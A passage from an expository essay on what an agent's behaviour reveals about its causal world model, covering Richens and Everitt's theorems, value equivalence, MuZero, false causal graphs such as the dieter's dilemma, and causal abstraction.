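Someone who wants to predict an agent usually has only a record of its behaviour, and can't find out what it would do after every possible intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such a record implies. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model, possibly a false one, and always takes the decision that this model ranks highest. An agent is "grounded" in an environment if its model correctly predicts the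 results of each decision it could take there, so grounding only requires the model to be right about the effects of the agent's own actions.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two models that give the same probabilities for blood pressure and health under each treatment. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had without it.

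| Share of patients who are healthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model chooses treatment 1 at first. After the second drug arrives, an AI with the first model continues with treatment 1, while an AI with the second switches to treatment 0. Nobody could have told from an AI's earlier record whether it would switch, because until then the two AIs had behaved identically and predicted the effects of their own treatments perfectly.

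The record shows how patients with that blood pressure respond, but the other 60% might respond to having it in any way at all. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for when the record is enough. In this example, an observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment 1 only if

P₁(that blood pressure, healthy) + P₀(that blood pressure, ill) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under each treatment before the second drug. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Since neither term can exceed the share of patients with that blood pressure, the test can succeed only if more than half of them have it already. The record does still narrow the possibilities. The difference between the healthy shares that the AI expects from treatment 1 and treatment 0 could have been anything from −1 to 1, but the record restricts it to between −0.4 and 0.8.

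Records from several environments narrow the range further. This fits Theorem 1, in which an observer who knows the agent's choices after every intervention has no uncertainty left about the graph. At the other extreme, the AI might learn that something had changed the causes of blood pressure, but not how they had changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains.

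They also consider an AI that pursues something slightly different from the health measure in the record. If at least 90% of officially healthy patients are also healthy by the AI's own measure, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, the range goes back to between −1 and 1.

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that the agent's utility function is known. Without this assumption, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairs of goals and models, as *Math for AI safety* points out. If an agent flips its bet at q = 2/7 and cares equally about winning either way, it believes p is 0.3. If winning a bet on 1 is worth twice as much to it as winning a bet on 0, it flips when P(Y = 1) is one third, so the same flip implies that it believes p is about 0.07. An experimenter who knew that the agent cared only about the bet and Y could first measure this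 preference by setting Y to 1 or 0 at known odds. Someone with only a record of the agent's past bets couldn't separate the preference from the belief.

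## How much must an agent that achieves many goals know about its environment?

A robot that cleans, fetches and repairs things in one building has many goals, but the rules of its environment stay the same. It may never have to predict what would happen if somebody else changed those rules, so it may need less causal knowledge than an agent that adapts to every change.

### A regulator that ignores the weather

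Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied a regulator whose response combines with a system's state to determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if it minimized the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Their good regulator theorem shows only that some best regulator has a fixed response to each state.

To prove this, suppose a regulator responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't among the most successful. A most successful regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if the outcome is the same either way, and the simplest one doesn't vary it at all.

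Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. But a machine that keeps a darkroom dark by holding the shutter closed whatever the weather also counts as a model by this definition, even though its responses carry no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be equally successful without being models, although their title does not mention this exception.

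### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The darkroom machine doesn't need a model because it has only one, very easy goal. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, next or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot can achieve its goal either by carrying out a series of repairs on a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

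The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues assume the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. They also assume the environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

To see how the agent's choices reveal a transition probability, take the robot that looks after the barometer. If it holds the needle low, the next day has low pressure and a storm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Suppose we don't know this number. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

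- leave the needle alone on the first evening, then hold it low on 50 later evenings, with at most k low-pressure storms on the days that follow, or
- hold the needle high on the first evening, then hold it low on 50 later evenings, with more than k low-pressure storms.

In the general method, each of the 50 attempts has to start from the same state. The robot's first action commits it to a prediction. A perfect robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 9, because 9 is the median number of such storms. We subtract a half from 9 and divide by 50 to get an estimate of 0.17. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition kernel.

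For an agent that makes mistakes, the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, so the error for a perfect robot is at most 0.054. For a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the limit is 0.17. But if that robot keeps up even this low standard at a depth of 1,001, the limit goes back to 0.054. With so many attempts, one of the two alternatives is almost impossible unless k is close to the median, and a robot that chose it would fall short even of a tenth.

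The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If an action leads to a flood one time in a thousand, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by 0.0045, more than four times its true value. The agent could treat floods as impossible and still achieve every goal up to that depth as well as any agent could.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no form of training can produce a general agent without also producing a world model. They contrast this with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model because an agent can keep looking at it. Looking doesn't help with the either-or goals, because the robot has to commit before the first attempt. If it could watch ten attempts and then choose, it could often succeed without knowing anything beforehand. So the conclusion applies to agents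 that are good at tasks where they must commit early. The maintenance robot faces such a task if it has time either to repair the machine or to look for the engineer, but not both.

At a depth of one, the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can give one for a myopic agent, which always takes the action most likely to reach its goal on the next step. If all the actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. A myopic robot has to know that pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, but it doesn't need to know whether the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8.

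Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, then used a simpler version of the method to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them.

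However, these agents planned with explicit models that they had learned in training, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one. Much of the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average.

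### From average regret to wrong bets

An agent that does well at most goals and fails badly at a few is more realistic than one guaranteed to do well at every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi uses the same either-or goals but requires only a small average regret, and lets the agent choose at random.

A single bet shows how regret limits mistakes. Suppose the better side wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse side with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w wins with probability

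V = (1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2mw

The best achievable is 1/2 + m. Nayebi measures regret as the shortfall divided by the best achievable result, so

δ = 2mw / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side wins 75% of the time, m is 1/4 and the regret is two thirds of w. An agent with a regret of 0.02 then picks the worse side 3% of the time. But if the better side wins only 51% of the time, an agent with the same regret could pick the worse side about half the time. Low regret therefore guarantees good choices only when one side is clearly more likely to win.

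To recover a transition probability, we offer the agent a bet for every k from 0 to n, where n is now the number of attempts, not the depth of the goal. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" whenever k is below the median, so the number of such bets equals the median. For an agent that chooses at random, we add up its probabilities of betting that way, subtract a half and divide by n. The agent can get the close bets wrong, but their number grows only with the square root of n, and its regret limits its mistakes on the other bets.

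Theorem 1 puts these together. We choose a number γ between 0 and 1/2 and count a bet as close if m is below γ. If the average regret over all the bets is δ̄, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

With n = 400, γ = 1/4 and an average regret of 0.02, t is √3 and c is 2/3. The bound is then 0.087 + 0.030, or about 0.12, and the O(1/n) term adds less than 0.01.

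This guarantee is weak when there are many possible next states. In a world with eight states, the transition probabilities average 0.125, so guessing zero for all of them gives an average error of 0.125. A sharper form of the theorem replaces t/√n with 2t times the average of √(P(1 − P)/n), which is smaller when most transitions are rare. For the barometer robot, this lowers the bound to about 0.06.

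More attempts reduce the part of the bound that depends on n, but not the part that depends on regret. Suppose the true probability is 0.18 and the agent believes it is 0.30. If n is large, the agent bets wrongly when k is between 18% and 30% of n and correctly everywhere else, so its average regret is just under 0.12. Increasing n further barely changes this average. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent has to meet its standard on every bet, including those between 18% and 30%.

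### What the kernel leaves open

Both theorems recover the effects of the agent's own actions. This requires, as Nayebi puts it in Pearl's terms, that choosing an action have the same effect as do(action). If hidden influences make the two effects differ by up to some amount, the error bound grows by that amount.

The barometer robot with the reversed arrow could plan perfectly for any goal in its environment, at any depth, because its kernel is correct. Richens and colleagues make the same point about any state with two simultaneous parts, X and Y, because almost every kernel is compatible with an arrow in either direction between them. They conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged environment.

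The kernel also doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can open one of two doors and finds a prize half the time, whichever door it opens. In one building, a hidden coin toss decides whether there are prizes behind both doors or neither. In another, it decides which door has the only prize. If the robot opened the left door and found a prize, it would also have found one behind the right door in the first building, but not in the second. The two buildings have the same kernel, so a robot that sees only what is behind the door it opens can achieve every goal equally well without knowing which building it is in. Nayebi uses an abstract version of this example to prove that the theorem doesn't extend to counterfactuals. If nothing in the world is random, however, the kernel does determine what would have happened.

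### When the agent can't see the whole state

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. If the robot can see the needle but not the pressure, different underlying states can produce the same reading, and we can no longer infer a single transition probability from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues left this case open.

Nayebi replaces hidden states with tests. A test is a sequence of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as holding the needle low tonight and seeing a storm tomorrow. An agent that bets on such tests with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds, given everything it has seen and done so far, aren't close to even.

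Even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose an agent is about to see either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones, and the zeros have a probability of 0.6. Its best bet on every test would be the same if that probability were 0.9. To find the probability, we can offer the agent a lottery as an alternative to the bet and improve the lottery's odds until the agent switches, as with the forecaster's bets on storms. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.005 raises that limit to about 0.11.

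The agent also needs memory to do well on the tests. Suppose two histories end with the same needle reading, but the probability of a storm is 75% after the first and 25% after the second. An agent that stores both histories in the same way has to bet the same way after each. If it bets on a storm, it has no regret after the first history and a regret of 2/3 after the second, for an average of 1/3. Choosing at random doesn't reduce this average.

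But an agent has to keep only the distinctions that its tasks test. If two histories call for the same bets on every test, the agent can forget which one occurred, however different the hidden states behind them. If one answer is nearly always right, an agent can always give that answer and have low regret without any model, like the darkroom machine. The choice of tasks therefore determines how much of the environment's structure the agent must learn. (Nayebi also proves a result about when two agents must keep the same distinctions, which bears on the later question of whether different learners converge.)

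### How much one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the class of goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem unnatural, and ask what we can learn from an agent that is perfect at a single ordinary goal. Their agent maximises the total, discounted or long-run average of a reward that depends on the state. An observer starts by treating every possible table of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is best. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

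The proof uses symmetry. The agent chooses one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another policy is best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't matter. Learning which policy is best rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the environments.

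For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Fully describing such a world takes 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves nearly everything about the world undetermined. It shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. The result even applies to an agent that optimizes only for the next step, if it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because knowing that one action is better than another doesn't limit any single probability.

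The same number of bits is enough to write the policy down, and a very simple policy carries as much information about the environment as a complicated one. "Always close the shutter" carries n log₂ m bits if the observer knows that it is the best policy, because it rules out every environment in which opening the shutter would sometimes be better. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, and nothing in the machine has to resemble the environment. The amount of information also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior beliefs that treat the actions alike, but an observer who already suspected that one action was usually best would learn less. The proof covers only perfect agents that see the whole state, have no memory and never choose at random.

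### The match that success requires

An agent that succeeds at enough long goals must have an approximately correct model of what its own actions do. This model is a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. Two perfect agents with the same states and actions will have the same kernel if their goals are long enough, whatever they believed beforehand, so an agent's standpoint doesn't determine what the kernel should contain.

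Only an agent that actually achieves its goals in the world must have a model close to the truth. Consistent choices aren't enough because, as Richens and colleagues point out, if an agent plans well by the standards of its own model, asking the same questions recovers that model, even if it is false.

Agents with different actions can also both be right. Ann and Ben drew opposite arrows between the two chains' average prices, but each could plan perfectly with a kernel that has no arrow between the averages. This fits the model-relative view, because the effects of each person's actions are objective.

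A defender of the global view can add that each kernel is correct because it follows from a larger causal structure. The theorems are compatible with this, but they assume only that the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. Even that assumption can fail if the states are too coarse. Suppose "low pressure" covers both 970 and 995 hectopascals, and the pressure tends to stay the same from day to day. The chance of a storm tomorrow then depends on today's actual pressure, so the coarse states don't have a single kernel for the agent to match.

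## Can an agent plan well with a partial, coarse or false causal model?

A transition kernel covers every state and every action, and few real agents have a model that complete. An agent's model may be partial, leaving out some variables or actions. It may be coarse, with errors in details that don't affect the agent's choices. Or it may be false, with arrows that are missing or point the wrong way.

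### A model without the heater

Suppose a switch turns on a heater, which warms a room. When somebody presses the switch, the heater works with probability 0.8. The room gets warm with probability 0.9 if the heater works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The full graph is switch → heater → room, and it gives

P(warm | do(switch on)) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An agent that doesn't know about the heater can press the switch many times, count how often the room is warm, and learn a model with one arrow, switch → room, and the same probability of 0.74. This partial model is exactly right about the effect of the agent's only action.

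Suppose the heater wears out and works only half the time. The chance of a warm room falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a technician tells both agents about the fault, the agent with the full model changes one number and gets the new answer immediately. The other agent can't use this information because nothing in its model represents a heater. It has to start counting again, and after 30 presses its estimate will typically be off by about 0.09. If lighting a fire would warm the room with probability 0.6, the first agent lights a fire that evening, while the second keeps pressing the switch until it has seen enough cold evenings to lower its estimate below 0.6.

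The full model also helps if the agent gains new abilities. When the room stays cold after somebody presses the switch, the probability that the heater has failed is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so an agent that can repair heaters should check it. An agent that had to cope with every change to its environment, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, would need the heater in its model. But an agent that can only press the switch, in a house where nothing ever changes, can plan just as well without it.

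### Modelling only the actions that work

The model without the heater leaves out part of the state. A partial model can also leave out actions in situations where they wouldn't work. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study such models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An affordance is something that an agent's surroundings allow it to do. They give each action an intent, a probability distribution over what is supposed to happen. A state affords the action if the actual distribution of outcomes is within some distance ζ of the intended one. For example, a robot can pick up a block if its hand is next to the block, but not if its hand is on the other side of the room.

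Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version of Richens and colleagues' theorem for such agents. They allow the agent to fail sometimes, as long as the probability that it falls more than ζ short of the best achievable success rate on a task is below δ. For the afforded actions, we can then recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The chance that the error in a probability reaches

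½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) + ε

is at most ρⁿᵋ/(1 − ρ), where n is the depth of the tasks and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With n = 100 and both ζ and δ equal to 0.1, the first term is 0.055, and the chance of an error of 0.155 or more is at most 1.5%. The theorem doesn't cover actions that a state doesn't afford, so the robot can believe anything about what happens when it grabs at distant blocks.

The result assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful if they come from a false belief. An agent that overestimates the chance of a storm will lose a series of similar bets rather than a random selection.

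Leaving out actions makes planning much faster. If a task needs the right sequence of six actions and the agent has 50 to choose from, random search takes about 50⁶, or 15.6 billion, attempts on average. With only five actions, it takes 5⁶, or 15,625. But if the solution requires one of the other 45, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore have the planner occasionally try omitted actions and adjust how often it does this. They prove that for sequences of length L, this takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed rate for each task, or about 41 times as many when L is six.

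They also tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, with a large language model predicting the result of each action. With three blocks and a budget of four simulations, a planner that considered every action never found a rewarding state. When the language model first listed the possible actions, the planner needed 2.75 simulations on average and finished the task in five steps. These are averages over only four runs, and the number of calls to the language model didn't fall (43 compared with 40). It fell to about 16 when a program supplied a correct list, so using the language model's own list probably added many calls. In a separate test, a planner with a perfect simulator but a wrong list failed badly, which shows that a planner can fail even with a correct model of everything if it consults the wrong parts.

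### Predicting values instead of states

A coarse model can make wrong predictions and still lead to the right choices. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model only has to give correct answers to the calculations a planner actually performs. A typical planner rates a state by adding the reward it expects now to the value of the state it expects to reach next. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, this calculation is the Bellman update:

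T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The action a comes from the policy, r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in that set.

Suppose another heater leaves a room cold, mild or hot with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its owner values these results at 0, 5 and 10 points, so she expects 5 points from switching it on. A model in which the room always ends up mild also gives 5, so it works just as well for her. Then she starts growing seedlings, which are worth 10 points in a mild room and nothing otherwise. The true expectation is now 6 points, but the simple model gives 10. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both purposes.

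Requiring value equivalence for more policies and functions generally leaves fewer possible models. For example, describing the transitions of a world with 20 states and 5 actions takes 1,900 numbers. If a model must be value equivalent for five policies, each of which always takes a different action, and for ten independent functions, Grimm and colleagues' bound leaves at most 1,000 numbers free. With 20 independent functions, no numbers remain free, and the model must match the true transition kernel.

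Grimm and colleagues also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state, in small tasks such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. A small model trained to predict the whole next state uses part of its capacity on details that don't matter.

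Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) refined the principle in *Proper Value Equivalence*, which requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. For example, if the colour of the wallpaper never affects the reward, a model can contain any account of how the colour changes. But this freedom depends on the reward being fixed. A model that gave the correct value for every policy under every possible reward would have to be the true kernel. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent needs an accurate kernel because it has so many goals.

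*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a 2026 position paper, proposes judging a model's accuracy relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes. An experiment by Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, shows that a single measure of accuracy can be misleading. In their simulated grid, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for this task, and the other six, such as the position of a wandering object, don't. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all in the irrelevant numbers and 37% of the time with the other. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers.

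The planner in this experiment used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others could hardly have harmed its plans. The more informative result is that changing the task can reverse the ranking of models with the same total error. In one variation, a previously irrelevant colour determines which of two goals is safe to enter.

Training a model for value equivalence also doesn't guarantee that it will have this property. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and the program's own moves, but not the next position or screen. In three simpler environments, the model predicted rewards less accurately the further ahead it looked, and less accurately for action sequences the program was unlikely to take. In two of the three, models from early in training also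 misjudged the better policies the program learned later. When the researchers let the program search freely with its learned model, it failed completely in two of the three environments. MuZero's search normally favours the moves it has learned to expect, for which its model is most accurate.

The 2026 paper *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* describes a model, written as computer code, that matched the environment to within a billionth in every situation tested. An agent that planned with it still earned almost none of the available reward. A flawed model can pass any number of such tests if they never cover the situations on which the plan depends.

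### The dieter's dilemma

The economist Ran Spiegler describes a "dieter's dilemma" in which an agent has accurate data but the wrong causal graph. In reality, diet and health each affect the level of a chemical in the blood, but diet doesn't affect health (diet → chemical ← health). The agent believes that diet affects the chemical and the chemical affects health (diet → chemical → health).

Suppose half of people diet, health is a fair coin toss, and the chemical is at an abnormal level only in unhealthy people who don't diet. The population then divides into four equal groups:

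| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Diets | Normal | Normal |
| Doesn't diet | Normal | Abnormal |

Two of the three groups with a normal level are healthy, so the agent believes that a normal level gives her a 2/3 chance of health. She also sees that nobody with an abnormal level is healthy. If she diets, her level is sure to be normal, so she expects to be healthy with probability 2/3. If she doesn't, her level has an even chance of being normal, so she expects to be healthy with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. She believes that dieting raises her chance of health from 1/3 to 2/3, when it makes no difference.

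The barometer robot with the reversed arrow was right about all its own actions, but the dieter is wrong about the one decision she has to make. She could discover this from her own data. Her graph predicts that 2/3 of dieters are healthy, but only half are. It also implies that dieting makes no difference among people with a normal level, although all the non-dieters in that group are healthy and only half the dieters are. She misses these contradictions because she estimates each arrow separately and never checks the whole model against the data. Checking the overall rate of health would not reveal the error, because her model predicts the average of 2/3 and 1/3, which is 1/2, the true rate.

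Her belief also depends on what other people do. If a share s of the population diets, the believed benefit is 1/(2(1 + s)), which falls from 1/2 when almost nobody diets to 1/4 when almost everybody does. Suppose dieting is so unpleasant that people will do it only if they believe it raises their chance of health by at least 0.3. If everyone reasons like this agent, people will take up dieting when less than two thirds of the population diets and give it up when more does. The share can settle at two thirds, with everyone still wrong about the benefit.

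Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, give an example in which the feedback makes the error worse. A firm believes that education alone determines its workers' productivity. In fact, education is correlated with productivity only among workers from the majority group. As the firm hires more majority workers, education looks more valuable in its records. If majority workers are also better educated on average, this encourages the firm to hire even more of them.

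### Reading causal beliefs from choices

Ellis and Thysen credit Spiegler with being the first to model mistaken causal reasoning with graphs like these. Their own question is whether an observer can work out an agent's graph from its choices. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug that reduces amyloid plaques, protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Tangles are another sign of the disease. A simulated dataset contains 80 patients:

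| | Healthy, no plaque | Healthy, plaque |
|---|---|---|
| No tangles | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Tangles | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

A doctor who thinks plaque causes tangles will look at the bottom row, see that patients without plaque are healthier overall, and prescribe the drug. A doctor who thinks tangles cause both plaque and ill health will compare patients within each of the other rows, conclude that removing plaque lowers the chance of health by ten percentage points, and decide not to prescribe it. A drug company that watches a doctor's decisions can tell which graph she uses.

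Ellis and Thysen prove that an observer who sees an agent's choices across many datasets can identify two features of its graph: the common causes the agent adjusts for, and the shortest causal chains to the outcome from the action or any of those common causes. Graphs that share these features always lead to the same predictions, so the observer can't use the agent's choices to distinguish between them. The theorem assumes that the agent uses a single fixed graph, in which an arrow connects any two variables that both influence a third.

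*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences between interventions instead of its choices across datasets. The agent ranks actions such as "set the switch to on" and "if the room is cold, set the switch to on; otherwise do nothing". If its preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over outside influences and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. One axiom implies that the agent must be indifferent between two descriptions of the same plan. Halpern and Piermont also work out when only one causal model fits the agent's preferences.

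To find a particular causal belief, we describe the state of the world completely and ask whether the agent is indifferent between two interventions. Suppose it doesn't care whether we only turn on a switch or also make the room warm. This suggests it believes the switch alone would warm the room. The test works only if the agent cares about the room's temperature, since otherwise it would be indifferent whatever it believed.

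Neither theorem requires the agent's causal model to be true. The axioms concern whether preferences are consistent with one another, and the doctor could make consistent decisions using either graph.

### When experience corrects a false graph

A false model may not last if its predictions keep failing. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses a story from colonial India to show how an agent discovers a mistake. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras because he expects people to hunt them. People breed cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the population grows. In the formal version, he expects the bounty to reduce the snake population from 1 to 0 (on a scale from 0 to 2), but it rises to 2. This result had zero probability in his model, so he can't just adjust the model's probabilities and has to adopt a new model that includes breeding. He then withdraws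 the bounty.

In Halpern and colleagues' second story, a tribe believes that the sun will rise only if its members perform a ritual before dawn. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen as their model predicts, so they never learn that it would have risen anyway. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's action is best according to its beliefs and the results don't change those beliefs.

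Whether an agent discovers that its causal model is false can depend on which action the model leads it to take. The governor's false model predicts the same number of snakes without a bounty as the true model does, but it led him to offer the bounty, which exposed the error. The tribe's model differs from the true one only in what happens if they skip the ritual, and it leads them never to skip it. Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent's beliefs and actions eventually settle into a steady state if nothing in the environment is random, there are finitely many possible models, and the agent is able to consider the true one. But the agent can still hold a false model in that steady state, as the tribe does.

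When outcomes are random, an agent may never settle on one model. Suppose it must pull one of two levers, each of which wins half the time. The agent considers only two models: either the right lever wins 75% of the time and the left one 50%, or the reverse. If it keeps pulling the right lever, it wins half the time and becomes convinced that the left lever is better. Pulling the left lever for long enough convinces it of the opposite, so it keeps switching forever. Wins and losses are both possible under either model, so no result forces the agent to abandon both models. It will always believe, falsely, that its choice of lever affects its chance of winning. This false belief doesn't lower that chance, because the levers are equally good.

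Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but doesn't know what they lack. It assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a value to being surprised. The agent may try an action that looks bad according to its current beliefs, but mainly when the alternatives are poor, so a tribe that is satisfied with its sunrises has little reason to experiment.

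The tribe's model is wrong about what would happen if its members skipped the ritual, which they could do any day. Their experience has confirmed the model only for the action they take. MuZero's model is similarly limited, since it is most accurate for the moves the program usually makes. The tribe could discover its mistake by accidentally missing the ritual one morning, whereas the robot with the reversed arrow could try every action it has without finding a mistake.

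## When can the causal models of different agents be combined into one?

If a tribe believes its ritual makes the sun rise, a neighbouring tribe that performs no ritual would already know otherwise. By comparing causal models with its neighbour, the first tribe could correct its mistake without having to skip the ritual. But agents often use different variables, or describe the same things at different levels of detail, so they first need a way to tell whether their models agree.

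### Two routes to one prediction

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave a test for whether a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. It uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed variables into a state of the coarse ones, for example by adding up votes. The second, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i on an agreed list,

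τ(P(detailed | do(i))) = P(coarse | do(ω(i)))

This is the formal version of match by abstraction. The left side is the result of intervening and then coarsening, and the right side is the result of coarsening and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that if we can add a second intervention to a first in the detailed model, we can do the same in the coarse one.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. A campaign can run one or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model contains only the advertisements, each group's total vote and the winner. Suppose an advertisement raises the chance of a "yes" from 40% to 60% for everyone in one group. We can simulate the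 33 voters and add up their votes, or set the advertisement to run in the coarse model and read off the total. Both methods give the same distribution, with an average of 19.8 votes.

The example passes only because it allows few interventions. If somebody could bribe the third voter, the group's total would shift slightly but still vary, and no intervention that sets the total to a value would have this effect.

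Total cholesterol fails the test. In the earlier model, where each unit of LDL adds 2 to the heart disease score and each unit of HDL takes away 1, two diets can give the same total and different scores:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Heart disease score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diet | 130 | 50 | 180 | 210 |
| Second diet | 120 | 60 | 180 | 180 |

A model with only total cholesterol represents both diets as do(total = 180), so it must predict the same score for both. Rubenstein and colleagues use this to explain why some past experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced the disease. The model would be an exact transformation of the detailed one if a unit of either kind of cholesterol had the same effect. Ann's and Ben's models of average prices are both exact transformations, each with that person's own actions on the list, so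 two exact transformations of one detailed model can have arrows in opposite directions.

Beckers and Halpern think the test is too easy to pass, for two reasons. One is that a model can give the right probabilities and still miss a causal relation. Suppose a stairwell light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one always changes the light. If the upstairs switch is up half the time, the light is on half the time whichever way we set the downstairs switch. A model in which the downstairs switch does nothing therefore passes. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another case in which an exact transformation loses a causal link. Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is to require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the outside influences. The false model then fails, because it would make wrong predictions if the upstairs switch were up 70% of the time.

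The other reason is that people can choose the map between interventions separately from the map between variables. A convenient choice can make a bad model fit, much as Sofia made hers fit by deciding what counted as setting B. In Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, the map between variables determines the map between interventions.

If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third. A defender of the global view could hope to connect every correct model to the finest one by a chain of such transformations, while Rubenstein and colleagues remark that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model", and that it is "turtles all the way down". Their theorem supports neither position, because it holds whether or not the chain ends in a finest model.

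### Three lights and a cover

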